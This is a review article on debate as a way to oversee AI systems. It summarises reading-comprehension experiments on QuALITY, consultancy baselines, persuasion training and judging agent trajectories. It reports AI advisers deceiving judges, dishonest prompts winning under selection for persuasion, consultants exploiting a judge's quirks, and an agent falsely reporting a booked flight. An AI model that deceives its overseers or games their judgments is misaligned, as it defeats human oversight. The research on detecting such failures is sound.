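# What reading-comprehension debate experiments show about supervising AI agents by debate

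## How the reading-comprehension debate experiments work

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Two equally able AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less or is less capable decides which is right. The best-known evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the judge must answer a question about a short story that only the debaters can read.

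Developers want scalable oversight because training a model requires a signal that separates good output from bad. Software can supply that signal for arithmetic, or for code that comes with tests, but not for a long report on public policy, an example from *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). A person who does not understand the science behind the report cannot supply it reliably either. Scalable oversight gives that person AI help with checking the report. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol of this kind.

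### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for training AI systems. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win more often.

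"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never surveys every destination and consideration. The full case for an answer is a tree, with a branch for each possible objection and each reply to it, and it is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both agents are strong and each picks its best move, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

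Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes the idea precise. An algorithm takes the place of the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P alone, and problems in NP if one agent gives it evidence to check. If two opposed agents debate optimally over polynomially many turns, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

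For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count up to half that number. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only needs to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

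All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, they hope that honesty is the winning strategy at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). If it fails, training would reward skilled liars. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts later theorists' particular worry about obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest cases that one debater can build easily and the other cannot efficiently refute.

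The proposal also covers material too large for the judge to read. Debaters may reveal small pieces of it, provided they cannot falsify what they reveal. They need to show some evidence because debating a fact, such as whether a coin landed heads, is not useful if the judge never sees any evidence of it.

### One debate, step by step

Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot check, but experimenters must know the answer to score the judge. Researchers address this with a design called sandwiching, in which they give a non-expert judge a question that experts can already answer and test whether the protocol helps the judge perform at expert level. In a hidden-passage experiment, expertise consists of having access to the text.

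Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran the design mainly with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. One of their debates concerns a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. (They chose to publish this transcript because it went well, so it only illustrates the procedure.) The question is why Pashkov sold them the arms. Answer A is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Both debaters have the story. The judge has the question and the two answers, and starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

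The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Debater A quotes a passage in which police have arrested two Cubans, who complain that a fat little Russian framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moves to 70% for B, partly on the mistaken grounds that A's evidence never mentions arms. In the next round, A points out the error and adds a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge concedes the mistake, shifts to 60% for A, and asks A to show how the framing worked and B to quote more of the arms sale.

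Debater A then quotes a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he stole from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car, and notes that this happens after the sale. Debater B's longer quotation includes the moment when Pashkov pockets that invoice. The judge ends the debate with 99% confidence in A's answer, which is correct.

Each speech in these debates could run to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so a full round revealed less than 2% of an average story. The judge's score was

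log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and a mere 10% on the right answer scores about −3.3. Under this rule a judge does best, on average, by reporting honest beliefs. The charge of 0.05 for each extra round discourages a judge from waiting until the debaters have revealed the whole story. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability on that debater's own answer, with no charge for length, since a debater who expected to lose would otherwise have had a reason to lose quickly.

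In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Their debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both models reasoned in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge, then wrote their arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each. The judge, a person or another model, read the finished transcript and chose an answer. In an interactive version, the judge could also comment and ask questions between rounds.

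Both designs depend on verified quotes, excerpts that software has confirmed to appear word for word in the source. In the version with AI debaters, a program strips punctuation and capitals from the excerpt and the story, then looks for an exact match. It labels each excerpt verified or unverified, and the experimenters tell the judge to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to notice. The check covers only wording, so a genuine quote can still support the wrong answer, as Debater B's line about disturbances near the United States did.

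These games differ from the 2018 proposal in three ways that affect how to interpret the results. The experimenters assign the answers, so one debater always argues for the truth and the other against it. A debater whom the judge catches in a lie does not automatically lose, because even an honest debater can misread a story. The debaters in both studies are existing models or people who argue as instructed, without training on the judge's verdicts. The studies therefore test inference-time debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was for debate training, which updates a model on the verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged, so an inference-time experiment is a proxy for debate training.

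### Where the questions come from

Scoring a judge requires questions with one agreed answer. Most of these experiments take theirs from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether models could understand a whole document. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten four-option questions about it.

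Two sets of annotators then tried the questions. Those in the timed condition could see the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or search for a keyword, and had five more seconds to answer. Those in the untimed condition read the whole text first. They also marked whether each question had a single best answer and which wrong option was the best distractor. The official answer is the majority vote of the untimed annotators and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues removed every question that had no majority answer or that most untimed annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. Roughly half of those form the HARD subset, the questions that most timed annotators got wrong.

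The debate researchers filtered again. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if all of the following held:

- every untimed annotator chose the official answer;
- every untimed annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous;
- fewer than half of the timed annotators got it right;
- the writer's own answer matched the official one;
- the untimed annotators' average rating of the context needed was at least 1.5, on a scale where 1 means a sentence or two and 2 means at least a long paragraph or two.

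They then cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. For the experiments with human judges, they also checked the questions by hand and removed those that made no sense with two options, such as questions with "all of the above" among the answers.

The remaining questions are ones that skimmers get wrong and careful readers agree on, though the agreement is still imperfect. Michael and colleagues, who used similar filters, asked their debaters afterwards whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it a toss-up 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right another 3%.

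The stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. A human judge can therefore rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. A model used as judge might do so more often, because these public-domain stories may well have been in its training data.

### What debate has to beat

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for judges' accuracy after a debate. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions. The consultant gets twice the space of one debater, so that a round contains as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. On the Pashkov question, a consultant argued for answer B with no opponent to bring up the planted invoice, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

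The researchers describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards outputs that the second model rates highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the assistant learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy deliberately produces this failure by having the adviser try to convince the judge of a false answer in half of the cases.

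Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline because a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. They also studied open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes correct, and open debate, in which one debater does so and the other takes the opposite side. Open consultancy is closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in a consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

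The other comparison is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help from anyone. Without the text, the judge sees only the question and the two options, and pure guessing gives 50%. This is the floor. It also serves as a check on memory, since a model that does much better than chance here may know the story already. With the text, the judge reads the story and answers, which gives a reasonable ceiling. Khan and colleagues express a protocol's success as the share of the distance between the two that it recovers:

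(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy without the text) ÷ (accuracy with the text − accuracy without the text).

In a hypothetical example, if a judge scored 50% without the text, 90% with it and 80% after a debate, debate would have recovered three quarters of the gap between the first two scores. This measure makes sense only when the experimenters have hidden information from the judge. On a mathematics problem that the judge and debaters can all see, the only baseline is the judge's score when answering directly, and debate has to beat it.

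### The record of an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or writing to a customer. The full record of this work is its trajectory, which *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ordered list of the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and whatever the tools return. What the agent reports in the trajectory can differ from the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

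A judge of a trajectory therefore has to decide several things. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a judge model for agents that operate websites. The model receives the goal, the sequence of actions with the agent's reasoning, and the first and last screenshots. It must determine whether the agent succeeded, whether it repeated actions without making progress, and whether it took unnecessary actions that had unintended side effects. Pisupati and colleagues distinguish judging the final result from judging every step, which is slow. They cite a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one trajectory on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer about an hour.

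The judge must decide some things that are not written down anywhere. Li and colleagues imagine an agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Its instructions name a question and perhaps some data. The agent must make many choices that have more than one defensible option, and it must follow rules that nobody thought to state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. No question writer has prepared two candidate answers and marked one of them correct. The 2018 proposal did anticipate systems that act, and it suggested one debate per action because an agent can work out each action only after taking the previous one.

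The reading-comprehension experiments could inform the supervision of AI agents in three ways. First, they could show whether debate can help a judge at all. A single clean setting in which judges do better with two opposed debaters than with one adviser, or with none, is enough to show that it can. Second, they could help predict how accurate a judge would be on agent trajectories. This is much more demanding, because the measured percentages would have to hold despite changes in the material, in what the judge has to decide, and in the nature of the debaters' advantage over the judge. Third, even if no percentage carries over, engineers might still learn how to set up a debate about an agent's work from comparisons within the experiments (with and without verified quotes, one round or several, assigned sides or chosen ones).

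## Results when the judge cannot see the text

The first debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. Their judges could look at the story briefly, so it was not fully hidden.

### The null results of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They worked in three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and the excerpts for both answers, and with the story, excerpts and arguments.

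Judges did best with the excerpts and no arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% when judges also had the arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments because they found them misleading.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they had not rebutted them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. They also gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Neither round of arguments helped. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and these differences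 were not significant. Paying judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure did not reveal a benefit either.

Michael and colleagues, who got a positive result the next year, suggest several reasons for the difference. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments. The people who wrote the 2022 arguments knew how many rounds there would be, so they knew when no rebuttal could follow. Their judges also could not ask questions. Michael and colleagues changed all of this at once, so their data cannot show which change mattered. They also made a different comparison. Parrish and colleagues had compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone, whereas Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant and never tested quotes alone. Both results could therefore be right, because two debaters may help a judge more than one consultant does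 even if their arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotes.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. The judge's final answer was right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The difference is statistically significant. A gap this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the two protocols were equally good (*p* = 0.04).

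That evidence is fairly weak, and slightly weaker (*p* = 0.0487) after correcting for differences between judges. The researchers also introduced consultancy four months into data collection, when participants already had plenty of practice at debate.

The debates were shorter than the consultancies (2.7 rounds on average against 4) and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%), so debate did not help judges simply by showing them more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, and so needs less quotation. A consultant's claims face no opponent, and human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

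The judges' scores show the same pattern more starkly, averaging −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. The consultancy average is worse than the −1 a judge would get for skipping the session and reporting an even split.

The researchers then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict. Each protocol had only about two dozen, and one verdict could have several causes. In 46% of the debates that went wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In consultancy the most common failure, at 52%, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

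Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful advisers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is plausible, but a debater who gets better at finding evidence for the truth may also get better at defending a falsehood, and the researchers acknowledge the need to test which effect is larger.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Because the consultant's lies were so easy to spot, an opponent had little to add.

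### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues did get a gain from AI debaters after making them more persuasive with a method called best-of-*N*, which doesn't use the correct answer. In their main experiment, where *N* was 16, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument on each turn. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each version beside a stock reply from the other side and assigns a probability to the debater's answer. The version that leads to the highest probability goes into the debate.

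| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

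The model judge's 48% without help is no better than guessing, so it was probably not recalling the stories from its training data. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, except for the 60%, which comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is a rougher comparison. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who only read the finished transcript. This counts against the idea that the 2022 judges failed because they couldn't ask questions.

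Khan and colleagues call the share of the gap that a protocol closes the "performance gap recovered". For the model judge in debate it is

(76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 28 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 63%.

The same calculation for consultancy gives 6 ÷ 44.5, or about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, the reported figure for debate is about 60%. The human figure is less certain because human judges were not tested with the text. The 89% accuracy of QuALITY's own annotators is used as a lower bound on how well humans do with the text. With that ceiling, debate recovers 28 ÷ 29, or 97% of the gap; with a ceiling of 100%, it recovers 28 ÷ 40, or 70%.

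To find out whether persuasiveness favours the truth, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with varying amounts of selection and revision. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above an unaided Claude 2.1, which gives it an expected win rate of 69%, compared with 50% for equally rated debaters. Each debater also had separate ratings for when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. Debaters were rated higher when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. When each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

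Consultants showed the opposite pattern. A judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often a consultant with the right answer convinces the judge and how often one with the wrong answer fails to. If a hypothetical consultant wins 80% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, the judge's accuracy is (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70%. If selection raises those win rates to 90% and 65%, accuracy falls to (90 + 35) ÷ 2 = 62.5%. A consultant who always won would reduce it to 50%.

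Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. They suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selection can improve their arguments for wrong answers more. In a debate, the opponent also becomes more persuasive and can quote whatever the debater defending the wrong answer leaves out.

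The link between debaters' ratings and judges' accuracy is looser for human judges. When Khan and colleagues had people judge debates from each of two weaker debaters, accuracy in debate fell, as expected. But people judged both debaters' debates about equally well, even though the two were 139 points apart in the ratings based on model judges.

### Quotes with and without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from verified quotes. They ran three versions of the debates and consultancies, with GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge. In the standard version, the advisers used both quotes and arguments. When they could only argue, accuracy fell because an adviser with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they could only quote, accuracy was much higher than in the standard version. Arguments helped the side that was wrong, even when combined with quotes.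 The researchers kept the arguments because the combination is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

Two years earlier, Parrish and colleagues had also found that excerpts alone did slightly better than excerpts with arguments. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said that they relied mostly on the quotes. Much of the apparent success of argument in these experiments may therefore come from the two debaters searching the story for relevant passages. A quotes-only version keeps some of the adversarial character of debate, since each side looks for passages that help its own answer, but it has little of the reasoning and rebuttal that the 2018 proposal relied on.

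Human judges got 12% of debates wrong. In 67% of those, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotes. In 26%, the right answer was difficult to show by quotation, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text (these categories overlap). A stronger debater could choose better quotes, but the other two problems come from the question itself. They occurred even though the researchers had selected questions on which careful readers agreed.

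Khan and colleagues say their results apply only to set-ups where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect useful forms of debate to depend on something similar, such as experimental data in a debate about physics, and they warn that stronger models may contain knowledge that no tool can easily cite or verify. Debate mostly failed to help in their trials on other datasets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a similar objection from 2024, that QuALITY experiments with verified quotes and privileged access to the text for debaters cannot fully test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

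### Training on the judge's verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained language models to debate. A 2023 attempt at this kind of training by Ansh Radhakrishnan had not made judges more accurate.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself. On each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each to the end. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely, to shift the model towards the higher-scoring speeches. As in best-of-*N*, this step did not use the correct answer.

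The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts. They point out that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Some of the fall in accuracy in that experiment may therefore have occurred because the judge tends to agree with whoever is speaking.

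Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). When the researchers trained consultants in the same way, accuracy showed no clear trend.

They also split the advantage of debate into parts by adding two new baselines. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

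- 68% with a single consultant;
- 72% when the judge assessed one consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the two assessments;
- 75% when the judge read both consultants together, though neither had seen the other's speeches;
- 77% in a debate.

So seven of the nine points between a single consultant and a debate came from hearing both sides, and only two from letting the sides respond to each other. The judge was just as accurate after one round, when neither side can rebut the other, as after two. Khan and colleagues' model judges likewise did best after one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation had little effect on the verdicts, which fits poorly with debate's central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They leave open whether the judge ignored good rebuttals or the debaters failed to produce any. The second explanation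 seems quite possible with a model this small.

Training changed what the debaters wrote. The final debater used 96% more quoted words than the version that had only imitated transcripts. The trained consultant repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the quirks of one judge.

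In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved the models' prompts without changing the models. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, flattery and deception; one of the deceptive prompts was "You lie". In each generation, the prompts competed in debates on QuALITY, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a model wrote variants of the survivors. As a control, they kept the worst members of a family of deliberately inept prompts. The researchers compared selecting prompts for winning with selecting them for helping the judge reach the right answer. Over 20 generations, selection for winning usually produced prompts that lost less accuracy on new questions, with a difference of up to about 14 percentage points.

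Reedi and colleagues also found that a prompt's Elo rating closely tracked the judge's accuracy on test questions, with a correlation of 0.892. That figure comes from only ten questions and the smallest of their three models, and it includes the inept prompts, which probably strengthen the correlation. But in an example run on 100 questions, logical prompts led for most of the run until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. They advise against optimising for persuasion alone. The earlier experiments, which used modest amounts of optimisation, may have stopped before dishonest strategies had caught up.

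### A judge who can check a few facts

In a small 2026 experiment, the judge had a limited ability to check claims against the source. The debates concerned three fictional continents, each with a page-long description that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued for three rounds, with three debates on each of 106 questions. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Before deciding, the judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular claim. That model could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

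| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With no checks and no verified quotes, the larger judge was right 98% of the time. This seems to conflict with the finding that arguments without quotes mislead judges, but the judge may have found many of the right answers more plausible from the wording alone. The experiment had no direct-answering baseline to rule this out. The debaters may also have been bad at lying, as GPT-4 was in 2023. The rise in errors when judges got a few checks is more informative than the low error rate with none. The result for 20 checks is weaker evidence because it covers only 39 debates, while each of the other results covers 318.

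For the larger judge, about 60% of the new mistakes began with a wrong reply from the checking model. In one debate, the judge's query was whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the checking model returned "no", which counted against the honest debater. A better checker would remove many of these errors but would help the smaller judge less. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a correct "yes", and treated that as support for the rest of that debater's case.

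## Results when the judge sees the same material as the debaters

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on other datasets, where it mostly failed to help. In one set of trials, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did alone with the best of several standard prompts. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to draw out false answers.

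Khan and colleagues suspected that these questions were too easy, since GPT-4 answered more than 70% of them correctly. But on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. Debate did not help a weaker judge either, as Claude 2 was no more accurate on MMLU with GPT-4's debates than without them.

They recommend QuALITY for two reasons. First, the judge cannot see the story, so it has to rely on the debaters. A judge who sees the whole problem can ignore them and use its own knowledge. Second, QuALITY's wrong answers are easier to defend, because a long story usually contains some lines that seem to support them. On datasets such as MMLU, a debater arguing for the wrong answer would often concede or point out its own mistakes, probably because its training had rewarded honesty.

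These are good reasons to study debate on QuALITY, but they make it an unusual task. The researchers chose it partly because debate worked there. Their positive results show that debate can help when the judge depends on the debaters for evidence and both sides have evidence to offer. The results are a poor guide to how often debate would help on a task chosen for other reasons.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

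In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a broader test, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The judge saw the same material as the debaters in six of the datasets, but in the other three only the debaters could read the article. Five of the six had text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated and four models of varying strength judged.

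Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares it with direct answering.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, debate gave a small benefit or none. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

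Even where debate helped, every judge, including Gemma, was most accurate when it simply had the article. Debate about a hidden document is therefore worthwhile only if the judge can't read the document, for instance because it is too long.

Most changes to the set-up had little effect. Judges did no better after three rounds than after one, and having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help either. Letting the judge reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges on the hidden-article tasks, but this effect was much less clear when nothing was hidden.

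Kenton and colleagues suggest that the comparison may be unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments. They also point out that the debaters' training in honesty may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. This would instead bias the comparison in debate's favor.

### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

A debate can give a judge evidence that the judge doesn't have, such as a line from a hidden story, and can also help the judge check reasoning about material already in view. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. They infer that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification.

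*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) expresses a related idea in mathematical terms. Let *X*₀ be what the judge has at the start, and let *Y* be 1 if a proposed answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A message *m* from a debater shifts the judge's log-odds by

log [*p*(*m* | *Y* = 1, *X*₀) ÷ *p*(*m* | *Y* = 0, *X*₀)].

If the judge starts at even odds and the message is four times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the message is equally likely either way, the odds don't change. Debate can therefore help only when the messages contain information beyond *X*₀.

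A verified quote from a hidden story can easily give even a perfect reasoner new information. When the judge can see a whole mathematics problem, the problem already determines the answer, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from any argument. A real judge can still learn something, because an argument may point out a mistake the judge would have missed. The 2018 proposal relied heavily on this kind of help, as in the prime-counting example, where nothing is hidden from the judge.

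### Consultancy as a weak baseline

Debate consistently beats consultancy, but this result is less impressive than it looks because a judge who hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who may hear only the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues say that a clear win over direct answering would be much stronger evidence for debate.

In the open versions of the two protocols, the answer the model chose to defend was right 84% of the time on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would therefore be 84% accurate, but would also approve all of the adviser's mistakes. If developers trained the adviser on those verdicts, they would reward its mistakes.

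In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as by one who had chosen the right answer. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly more likely to reject a right one. Overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, so the case for open debate depends on how much worse it is to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

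Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same point with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. Because current models usually choose the right answer, OpenTrust would score very well on judge accuracy even though it provides no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

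One test of this measure used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the debaters had a calculator, which the judge lacked. For an unaided judge or a simultaneous debate, the measure equals 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the average probability the judge gives the right answer. The unaided judge scored 1.24, a probability of 81%. The simultaneous debates scored 1.38 and 1.42, or about 85%. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so in this test the judge alone was a far better check on the AI than the judge with a consultant.

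The experiment provides little evidence about the calculator's effect, because the published averages combine debaters with and without one. The researchers also asked for wrong answers based on conceptual mistakes, since they expected a debater with a calculator to catch arithmetic errors. This left few mistakes that a calculator could expose.

### A critic who is free to agree

The best inference-time results without an information gap come from Elasky and colleagues, who used proposer-critic debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution with no critic.

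They score judges by macro-F1 because a judge can get a respectable accuracy by approving everything. F1 combines precision (how many of the solutions that the judge labels correct really are) and recall (how many of the correct solutions the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score for identifying correct solutions and its F1 score for identifying incorrect ones. If 60% of solutions are correct and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, the average of 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

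Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The last two columns of the table show, based on a review of transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
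| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
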